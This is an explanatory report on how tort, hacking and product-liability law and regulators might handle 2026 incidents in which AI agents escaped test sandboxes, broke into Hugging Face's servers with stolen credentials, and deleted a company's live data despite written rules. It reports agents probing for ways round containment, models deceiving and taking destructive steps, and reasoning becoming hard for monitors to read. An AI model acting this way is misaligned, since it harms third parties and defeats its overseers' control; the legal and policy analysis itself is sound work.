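The companies' internal messages would be the best evidence of motive, because they could show whether executives are as worried in private as in public and whether sales staff were involved in the warnings. Lobbying records would help test Ferguson's suspicion. A company that mainly wants to hold back smaller rivals should favour licences and audits, which cost a large firm relatively little, and resist strict liability or limits on the biggest training runs, which would cost it the most.

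Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is some evidence that the company isn't only advertising, because the delay could be expensive if competitors keep going. But the delay is mainly for security and alignment work, which Anthropic might have needed to do anyway. The delay would be much harder to explain as marketing if it continued after that work was finished, while rivals released better models.

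## Who pays when an agent causes harm

Lawyers can quote executives' warnings in court, whatever the executives meant by them. Four advocacy groups did so in November 2026 when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) repeats Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". Such statements matter in *tort law*, the part of civil law under which people claim compensation for harm, because they help prove what a company knew about a danger, which usually matters much more than the agents' goals.

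### Negligence and the unattended barge

Most claims over accidents are for negligence. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have (the *breach*), and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. California's general rule, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill".

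A claimant can often prove a breach without explaining what happened inside a model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says a court may infer fault simply from the fact that a self-driving car ran a red light. A court could draw the same inference when an agent leaves a supposedly sealed test and takes over a stranger's servers, regardless of why it did so.

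The duty of care may be a bigger obstacle for a company in Hugging Face's position. American courts usually refuse negligence damages for financial losses unless the claimant also suffered injury or property damage. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of part of Los Angeles. Hugging Face would probably have to argue that altering its servers damaged its property, and that its loss was more than staff time.

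To decide which precautions a reasonable person takes, lawyers often use a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk, and the employee who should have been minding it had been away for 21 hours. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

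*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a security tool reports that agents are on a machine outside their sandbox. Pausing the test for a day would cost the developer $200,000, and a break-in would cost another company $20 million. The developer should pause if the chance of a break-in is above 1%, because $200,000 is 1% of $20 million.

| | No earlier warning | After a public warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break-in that a reasonable developer would expect | 0.5% | 3% |
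| Expected harm (*P* × *L*) | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Cost of pausing (*B*) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Is it negligent to carry on? | No | Yes |

A court uses the probability of harm that a reasonable developer would have estimated from what it would have known. The warning changed that estimate, although it did not make the agents more dangerous. A pause rarely removes the whole risk, so its cost should strictly be compared with only the harm it would prevent. If half of the break-ins would have happened anyway, the pause is worth $300,000, which is still more than it costs.

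How much a warning raises *P* depends on how specific it is. The staff on duty can infer very little about an alert from a package store from Amodei's 25%, but a great deal from OpenAI's discovery that one of its own models kept looking for ways round its sandbox. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" in its August report, as Chesterman (2026) notes in *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?*, so the next defendant will find it harder to defend itself.

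A company can make itself easier to sue by publishing what it finds. Staying silent protects it only partly, because courts also consider what a company should have known, which now includes other developers' break-ins.

Real cases seldom have such clear figures, and American judges usually tell juries only to consider what a reasonable person would have done. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which facts matter than for predicting a verdict.

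### Whether an unexpected act breaks the chain

A careless defendant can still argue that something unexpected came between the carelessness and the harm. Courts have traditionally accepted this argument when a stranger's free and deliberate act caused the harm. If the agents counted as such strangers, the independent-agency reading would give OpenAI a defence.

But the defence tends to fail when the defendant's job was to guard against the wrongdoer, even if the wrongdoer is human. In 1962 seven boys from an English youth prison slipped away from an island camp at night, while the three officers in charge were in bed, and damaged a yacht. Britain's highest court held in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) that the government could be liable to the yacht's owner, even though the boys had acted of their own will, because the officers were there to control them.

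It is also enough that the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the details were not. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, relies on this. It says both that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". These claims are compatible, just as the owner of a vicious dog can foresee a bite without knowing which visitor it will bite. The state uses the same evidence as those who say developers have lost control, that models deceive and take destructive steps to finish their tasks, to argue that the operator failed.

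OpenAI would have a better chance with this defence in the Australian Medicare portal case. It had asked that agent to do research, not to hack, and the break-in came several weeks before the Hugging Face attack. A court would want to know whether anyone at OpenAI had already seen agents turn to hacking during ordinary tasks.

### "The AI did it" as a defence

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm can't claim as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

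The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The same section lets a defendant present any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or somebody else's share of the fault. OpenAI therefore couldn't answer a claim by arguing that its agents, not the company, did the hacking. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the attack, or that Hugging Face's users were careless to leave credentials in a public dataset. The claimant must still prove duty, breach and the other elements of the claim.

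When a company argues that an agent's act was so unexpected that it broke the chain of causation, it will be hard to tell whether this is permitted evidence about foreseeability or the banned defence in different words. The argument will probably be allowed if it rests on what the company could have known, but not if it rests only on the agent's independence.

Air Canada tried a defence close to the banned one in a small case that a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal's own description of this argument was that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and it called the argument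 "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The tribunal considered the chatbot just part of the website, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care and ordered it to pay $812.02 (Mondaq, *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*).

*Moffatt* is a weak precedent for the claim that companies can't blame their AI, though people often cite it as proof. A small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada apparently offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot was also doing the job the airline had given it, but doing it badly. A German court's decision in June 2026 also concerned an AI doing its intended job. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable for false AI summaries in its search results because they were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". It is harder to describe a break-in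 that a company never wanted as an expression of its business.

### When careful people still pay

Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays even after taking every reasonable precaution. Someone who keeps a tiger pays if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, however good the lock was. Losing control is no excuse, because the keeper accepted that risk by having a tiger. Under the traditional rule for dogs, owners are strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that their particular dog was unusually dangerous.

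The rule for dogs would fit AI models better, since most models do no harm and developers learn which ones are dangerous by watching them. By that analogy, OpenAI would have been strictly liable for harm caused by any model it had already seen break out. But a court would have to extend these animal rules considerably to apply them to AI.

A more promising route is the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. American courts generally ask whether the activity is uncommon and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Duke law professor Keith Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this category. The Hugging Face attack would be a difficult first case because it caused no physical harm.

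If a court looked past that, OpenAI's liability would depend on which reading of the incident the court accepted. On the operator-failure reading, ordinary care such as monitoring would have prevented the attack. That makes OpenAI negligent, but it also suggests that such tests are not abnormally dangerous. If instead the agents' own tendencies would defeat even a careful operator, OpenAI has a defence to negligence, but the same facts give the claimant a good argument for strict liability, which is harsher because it does not require fault.

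Lawyers disagree about which doctrine should apply. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence, with qualifications, partly because it takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. A developer whose model helps cure a disease collects only part of the value, so making the developer pay for every accident could discourage work that does more good than harm.

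Economists of law usually reply that courts in negligence cases examine how carefully a company ran its tests, but seldom whether it ran too many. A developer that takes reasonable care in ten thousand tests pays nothing for the accidents that care doesn't prevent. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too, which gives it a reason to run fewer tests.

### If an agent were an employee

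Employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of the job, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. They don't pay when an employee goes off on what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". A driver who stops for lunch during a delivery is still working, but one who takes the van to visit friends in another town is not. The usual American test is whether the employee was acting independently and didn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer's.

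*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on agents and tort law, compares an AI agent's "autonomous drift" to this sort of departure. On that comparison, OpenAI would probably have to pay for the Hugging Face attack, because its agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them. A salesperson who cheats to meet a target is likewise still doing the employer's work. An agent that broke into servers to satisfy some lasting aim of its own would be on a frolic, and the company could escape liability. The rule would then give the most protection to developers of the most independent, and most dangerous, agents.

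Under current American law, an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which courts often follow, treats only persons as agents. It describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction unexpectedly. A victim therefore can't make a company pay automatically for harm caused by its software, as it would for harm caused by its staff. Nor can the company argue that the software was on a "frolic", the legal term for an employee's departure from work for their own purposes. Even with human staff, that defense doesn't excuse an employer who supervised them carelessly.

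A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes making anyone who deploys a model liable for what it does, as if they had done it themselves. Where liability depends on intent, a court would ask whether the AI had that intent, even if no person did. Evidence that the agents knew Hugging Face was out of bounds would then count directly against OpenAI.

### Products that nobody sold

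Makers of defective products are strictly liable for the harm those products cause, and claimants have begun to sue AI companies on this basis. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, includes strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn.

American product liability is difficult to apply to the Hugging Face attack because it covers companies that sell or distribute a product. Most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, but without the filters in the customer version. It would be hard to prove a defect in a product from the behaviour of a version nobody could buy.

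EU liability law is about to become stricter. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it, according to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the company was careless. Judges can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, or if the company refuses to disclose evidence.

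Even so, the directive would hardly have helped Hugging Face. It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and only individuals can claim under it. It also excludes damage to data used for professional purposes. A maker isn't liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Using a product for the first time in the EU in the course of business can count as putting it into service, even without a sale. A lawyer could argue that this includes an internal test, but only if the test ran in the EU.

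The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. It has since withdrawn the proposal (Medsker and Virmani, 2026, *The accountability vacuum*).

Product liability is the doctrine in which an agent's aims matter least. A court can rule on an injury caused by a lawnmower without considering whether the machine had aims.

### The suits over the 2026 break-ins

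Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has no plans to sue. Others have sued instead.

The public interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) was the first to sue, on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, based partly on an alleged breach of California's hacking law. LASST uses AB 316 to head off the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). LASST also has to show that it was itself injured, and it cites the "dozens of hours of work" that its staff diverted to briefing officials and the public about the attack, which is a slight injury compared with Hugging Face's. OpenAI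 calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's own suit is the more serious threat. The state alleges unfair competition and *public nuisance*, which is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, in this case the safe use of connected computers. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state wants a court order, fines of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits.

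The state can bring a nuisance claim without proving that the agents hacked the state's own servers, but courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that paint companies must help pay to remove lead paint from homes. Four years later Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against an opioid maker.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a fair complaint about enforcement but a poor defence to negligence, because a danger that every laboratory has identified is foreseeable. Common industry practice is not necessarily a defence either. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a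 storm because their tugs had no radios to receive the warning. Few tugs carried radios then, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

The four groups that quoted Amodei also ask only for court orders. None of these suits seeks damages for Hugging Face, so the company may well pay for its own clean-up even if OpenAI loses them all.

### Dividing the bill

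OpenAI both developed and operated the agent, so few others could share its liability. The main candidates are JFrog, whose package store had the flaws, and the people who left their credentials exposed.

The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, involved at least four companies. Brinsa identifies the coding agent as Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS operated the agent, and a cloud provider held the data. Brinsa distinguishes between the decisions of those who build a system, those who deploy it and those who make the request, and warns that "developer" is too vague to tell them apart. In Brinsa's example, a user asks an agent to draft a reply to a customer. The agent sends private information because one company connected it to customer records and email, and another configured it to send messages without asking.

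Suppose the deletion cost PocketOS $100,000, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to PocketOS for leaving the credential within reach, 30% to the cloud provider for not asking for confirmation, and 20% to Cursor and Anthropic together. PocketOS could then recover at most $50,000. It might get much less, because a business that has lost only money usually has to rely on its contracts, and software suppliers commonly cap what they owe. If PocketOS paid the cloud provider $5,000 a year and the contract limits liability to a year's fees, the provider would owe $5,000 instead of $30,000.

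A rental firm that lost its bookings would have a simpler claim, because it could sue PocketOS for breach of contract and leave PocketOS to argue with its suppliers.

AB 316 leaves this division in place, since it allows evidence of other people's fault. The agent's disobedience would mainly affect Cursor and Anthropic's share of the responsibility. If the model tends to break written rules, what they supplied looks faulty. If any agent would occasionally break them, more of the fault lies with whoever relied on a written rule to protect live data. Lior thinks developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that companies that host and deploy models should bear a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

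### Where existing law may run out

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) uses economic analysis of law to conclude that AI largely fits traditional liability. The Hugging Face case supports this view because it involves an identifiable company with money, logs and a history of warnings.

Medsker and Virmani see an "accountability vacuum" instead. They argue that no single party controls the whole chain, agents act faster than people can step in, and the law assumes a sequence of human decisions. The first two points fit PocketOS well, but neither fits OpenAI, which controlled most of the chain and had days to act.

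Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, takes a position between these. He thinks the law can deal with many mistakes made by agents, and that the harder questions arise when "delegation becomes loss of control". People who delegate a task are normally responsible for it because they can check the work and withdraw the authority. If an operator loses those abilities through no fault of its own, it has breached no duty that would support a negligence claim, and it has no employee whose actions it must answer for. Unless a court applies strict liability, the victim bears the loss. No incident in 2026 clearly involved this kind of loss of control.

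Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points to agents that have no owner. Someone harmed by such an agent could still look for the developer, but a developer who released the model years earlier might not have been careless.

Liability also fails when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, because the threat of damages beyond its assets does little to deter it. According to the four groups' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In a 2024 paper, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts should use smaller accidents to charge companies for the disasters they risked. Suppose a test carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but if the test ends in a minor break-in, ordinary damages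 might be $2 million. Punitive damages would usually cover only part of the difference, because the US Supreme Court generally keeps them below ten times the ordinary award, or $20 million here.

*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three legal changes to hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, while experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. Relying on lawsuits makes the gaps in existing law matter more.

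### Which doctrines depend on the agents' aims

| Doctrine | Does it matter whether the agents had aims of their own? | What decides the case instead |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Little, if the behaviour was foreseeable | Warnings, and the cost of precautions |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Yes, if those aims would defeat a careful operator | Whether the harm is of the right kind |
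| Employer's liability | It would, if software could be an employee | It can't, in current US law |
| Product liability | No | Whether the company sold the product or put it into service |
| AB 316 | No, it bars the defence | The rest of the claimant's case |

A court could decide most of the claims now available over the Hugging Face attack without settling what the agents were. The dispute over their aims matters much financially only if a company can show that it took reasonable care. OpenAI would struggle to show that it did so in July, because it restarted the tests within two days of rebuilding a store that its agents had taken over.

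## Whether hacking laws reach an agent's break-in

A company whose carelessness lets its agents cause damage may have to pay for it, but under the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), a prosecutor has to prove that somebody intended the break-in. If the agents attacked Hugging Face for ends of their own, the intent was theirs, and software can't be prosecuted. If OpenAI's failures explain the attack, the company was careless, which isn't the same as intending to break in. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) traces the problem to the law's assumption that a human intended the break-in.

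### The elements of the crime

The most relevant offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a "protected computer".

| What a prosecutor must prove | The Hugging Face facts | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| A person did it | The act's definition of "person" includes companies but not software | Yes, if the agents' acts count as OpenAI's |
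| Access | Agents ran commands on 41 production servers | Yes |
| No authorisation | They used other people's credentials and went where Hugging Face let no outsider go | Yes |
| A protected computer | This means almost any computer connected to the internet | Yes |
| Information obtained | They took four private code repositories and many credentials | Yes |
| Intent | No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted the access or knew of it | No |

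The Justice Department's own rules make the intent requirement harder to avoid. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today".

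OpenAI did intend its agents to hack the target servers in the exercises, but those were its own test machines, so it could give permission. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, so someone who shoots at one person and kills another is guilty of murder. If someone fires at a target on a rifle range and kills a passer-by, there is no criminal intent to transfer. That shooter is not guilty of murder, but may be guilty of manslaughter if they were very careless. The CFAA has no equivalent of manslaughter for break-ins. It does punish people who cause damage recklessly, or even through no fault of their own, but only if they got into the computer intentionally.

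The act is much easier to apply when a person intends the access. In March 2026 a federal court relied on it to bar the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help people shop on Amazon, according to a commentary by the lawyer Zefang Wu. Perplexity meant its agent to be on Amazon's site, so it could hardly deny intent. A June 2026 executive order on prosecuting AI misuse also targets people who use agents to access data unlawfully, according to Forkast's *who is the defendant when an ai agent acts autonomously*.

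California's hacking law is slightly broader, since it also covers someone who knowingly "causes" a computer to be accessed. The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology may show whether launching the agents was enough to count as causing access, though the "knowingly" requirement is still an obstacle to liability.

### Ohm's substitution

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident. Ohm said the result would "read like a criminal indictment" that included the defendant's confession.

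American companies are generally guilty of crimes that their employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. If the agents had been employees, their intent would have counted as OpenAI's. The agents admitted in writing that Hugging Face was out of bounds, which is the sort of evidence of intent that prosecutors hope for. Ohm's substitution therefore treats the agents' conduct as the company's own, and shows that the law lacks a rule connecting the two.

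Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports Ohm's view that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses a test much like Ohm's, based on whether a human who took the same actions would have broken the law. Its main objection is that judges and jurors might struggle with the comparison when agents do things that would be very hard for people. That problem is minor in this case because human hackers routinely use stolen credentials.

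Investigators may not be able to rely for long on the "confession" in an agent's readable reasoning. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people can't clearly interpret. He answered, "Minus 12 months." A year earlier, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. Hobbhahn wants Congress to require developers to keep models' reasoning readable. Without readable reasoning, investigators would find it much harder to establish what an agent knew, though they could still establish what it did.

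Ohm proposed two changes, both aimed more at compensation than punishment. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes the first as a right under the CFAA to sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. The CFAA already lets victims sue, but only over a violation of the act, so they must meet the same intent requirement. The act also rules out suits over the "negligent design" of software. Ohm's proposal would need to address both restrictions to help a company like Hugging Face.

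The second change is strict liability when an agent causes serious injury or death, or damages critical infrastructure. A hospital's patients could then bring a claim without proving anyone's intent, but the change would probably not have covered the July attack.

The other witnesses focused on the agents and what outsiders can learn about them. Chris Painter, METR's president, reviewed its findings on the attack, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked Congress to require developers to disclose their incident logs to third parties. These logs would also help prosecutors because they record what each employee knew and when.

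Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described a more conventional crime, in which an AI system directed an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. The human attacker wanted to break in, so proving intent would be no harder than if the attacker had used an ordinary password-guessing program.

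### A program that spread too far

The closest precedent dates from November 1988, soon after the CFAA became law, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security without disrupting anyone's work. The worm checked whether each machine already had a copy and normally didn't install another if the machine reported one. Because administrators could program their machines to report a copy falsely, Morris made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven.

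Robert Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would check whether a computer already had a copy. Copies piled up and machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres across the United States. Dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

Morris argued that he was not guilty because he never meant to cause damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court in New York rejected that argument, holding that "intentionally" in the act, as it then stood, applied to getting into the computers and not to the harm that followed. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

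OpenAI resembles Morris in some respects. It launched software that chose its own route through other people's machines, and the consequences went far beyond what anyone at the company wanted. Morris's case also makes it difficult to argue that access doesn't count when a program carries it out, since Morris didn't select each computer or break into it by hand either.

But Morris built his worm to enter strangers' computers, and was surprised only by how many copies it made. OpenAI had put its agents in a sandbox to keep them off such computers, and was surprised that they got in at all. In 1986, Congress tightened the law's wording from "knowingly" to "intentionally". A Senate report from that year, which the court quoted, said the aim was to punish deliberate intrusions and not "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless ones". On the public record, OpenAI's conduct was mistaken, inadvertent or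 careless rather than deliberate.

A company would be in Morris's position if it sent an agent into a rival's server and the agent then wrecked ten more machines there. It would be in nearly the same position if its staff saw agents inside a stranger's network and left them running. If an OpenAI engineer had watched the attack on 12 July and decided to let the test finish, a jury could reasonably infer that the company meant the access to continue.

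### Using the earlier warnings

Because OpenAI had warnings before the attack, one option is to use *recklessness* instead of intent. Recklessness is usually defined as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A prosecutor's strongest evidence would be the restart of testing on 7 July, but someone must still have been aware of the risk. Responders were not reckless if they thought they had closed the agents' way out, though they were perhaps careless.

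Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that after several incidents, companies can no longer claim they didn't know their agents might break into outside systems. He would accept that excuse only from the first organisation. OpenAI has some claim to it, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had discovered the earlier break-ins by OpenAI's research agent and Anthropic's models by the time of the July attack.

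Knowing that agents sometimes break out also differs from knowing that a particular run will. Suppose that each of 10,000 runs has a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending in a stranger's computer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%

The operator is then almost certain that a break-in will happen, although each run is very unlikely to cause one. Criminal courts are wary of treating this kind of near-certainty as knowledge. A construction company that builds enough towers can be almost sure that a worker will eventually die, but that doesn't make it guilty of murder.

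Security researchers have good reason to worry about a recklessness standard for access. They scan large parts of the internet and test attack tools that sometimes behave unexpectedly, and a prosecutor could decide afterwards that the risk was unjustifiable. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy, which Bailey helped develop, of not charging people for good-faith security research. But a policy is easier to undo than a law, and this one does not stop private suits.

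*Wilful blindness* would require less change, because courts already accept it as a substitute for knowledge. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's lack of monitoring doesn't meet that test unless somebody left the monitor off to avoid finding out. Trust in the sandbox and the cost of monitoring are more likely explanations. Even if wilful blindness were proven, it would only substitute for knowledge, and the CFAA requires intent.

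Another approach is to add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals that a customer made by cashing several cheques at once. An appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Under that rule, OpenAI had known about the agents' message board since May, even though the leaders handling the July response had not.

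Other courts have resisted pooling employees' knowledge, because it can produce a guilty state of mind that no person had. A company could also respond by discouraging staff from writing down what they notice. But refusing to pool knowledge rewards a company for keeping its teams apart. Pooling would help only a little here, because even together, OpenAI's employees did not know that agents were in Hugging Face's servers.

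### An offence of failing to contain an agent

Congress could instead make poor containment a separate crime. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, would go some way towards this by amending the CFAA. Roll Call reports that the bill would make users liable for reckless deployment. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Murphy said executives might go to prison.

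All leading developers test their models' hacking ability, so the requirement to know what an agent can do would exclude hardly any of them from criminal liability. A developer's guilt would then depend almost entirely on whether its precautions were reasonable. This is roughly the test for negligence, except that the penalty could be prison instead of damages.

Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, partly because such laws are supposed to be "technology neutral". A rule only for AI agents would treat an escaped agent more harshly than an escaped worm that did the same damage.

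The effect on research could be serious too. A university team that tests an agent in a sandbox would risk prosecution if the sandbox had an unknown flaw. Someone who publishes a model for others to download can't contain the copies. Developers might also stop looking for past break-ins. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its test records, and a criminal lawyer might have advised against that search.

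A defence modelled on British bribery law could soften these objections. In Britain, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe, but it has a defence if it had adequate procedures to prevent this. An American offence could include a similar defence for operators that monitored their tests, stopped them promptly and told the victims. OpenAI would have struggled to use such a defence in July because it wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning.

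### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

Britain's main hacking law has much the same gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence only if they intend to access a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. They need not intend to access any particular computer, which would make it easy to convict someone like Morris, whose program found its own targets. But the section wouldn't cover an operator that, like the UK AI Security Institute, meant its agents to attack only a simulated network.

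Section 3 covers people who are reckless about whether they impair a computer, but only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised. United States law has the same requirement.

### Charges and bills by December 2026

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no prosecutor had filed criminal charges over the OpenAI break-ins by 13 October. Coverage of a House hearing on 2 December mentions none either. At that hearing, the Republican congressman Eric Burlison wanted to find out where existing laws fall short before passing new ones, and he named the CFAA as one that might already apply, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

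Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, also urged Congress to use existing law. He told the committee that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", such as designing the sandboxes and issuing the credentials, and that the law can require operators to make those decisions with reasonable care. This view attributes the incidents to operator failure. It supports a civil claim well but not a CFAA charge, because Congress left failures of reasonable care out of that law in 1986.

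Reports differ on whether Senators Hawley and Murphy have introduced their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, says they have, while LaCasse mentions only plans to do so. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A later version could not make OpenAI's conduct in July a crime, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

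## What regulators can demand

Regulators can demand a company's records, fine it or keep its models off the market, depending on the law that empowers them. They don't need a victim who is willing to sue or proof that somebody intended a break-in. How they should use those powers depends partly on why the agents got out.

If operators were at fault, regulators mainly have to enforce ordinary duties to take care, monitor tests, keep logs and tell people promptly when something goes wrong. A company that does these things can go on building stronger models. But if agents can escape from operators who do all of them, enforcing the duties would improve the records of the next break-in but do little to prevent it. Governments would then have to limit which models companies may train or run.

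Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, wants to enforce existing duties. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson thinks new laws should wait until product liability and consumer protection law have proved inadequate. Neil Chilson gave Congress similar advice. The employees who signed the July letter want ways to slow AI development deliberately, and Altman and Brockman want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes.

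Many people want both limits and duties. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about people losing control of AI, yet he asked senators for a modest rule requiring developers to disclose their incident logs. Without such logs, nobody outside the companies could tell whether careful operators were losing control too. A limit can also depend on a duty. A government could let a company train its next model only after the company shows that it can monitor its current one. If carelessness explains the incidents, this rule would hardly slow a careful company. If it doesn't, the rule would stop training at roughly the point where monitoring fails, provided somebody can define what counts as adequate monitoring.

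### Safety promises as evidence

The FTC's main power here is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices and doesn't mention AI. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how both prohibitions could apply.

A practice is *deceptive* if a claim or an omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. Suppose an AI company's sales slides promise that its agents run in sealed environments, but nobody has tested whether they are sealed. The slides break this second rule even if no agent gets out. Brinsa contrasts this kind of sales material with the prompt that told Claude it had no internet access, which was false but wasn't advertising.

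Investigators can use a company's safety promises as evidence by comparing what it told people in sales material and published safety reports with what internal records, such as incident logs, show it knew at the time.

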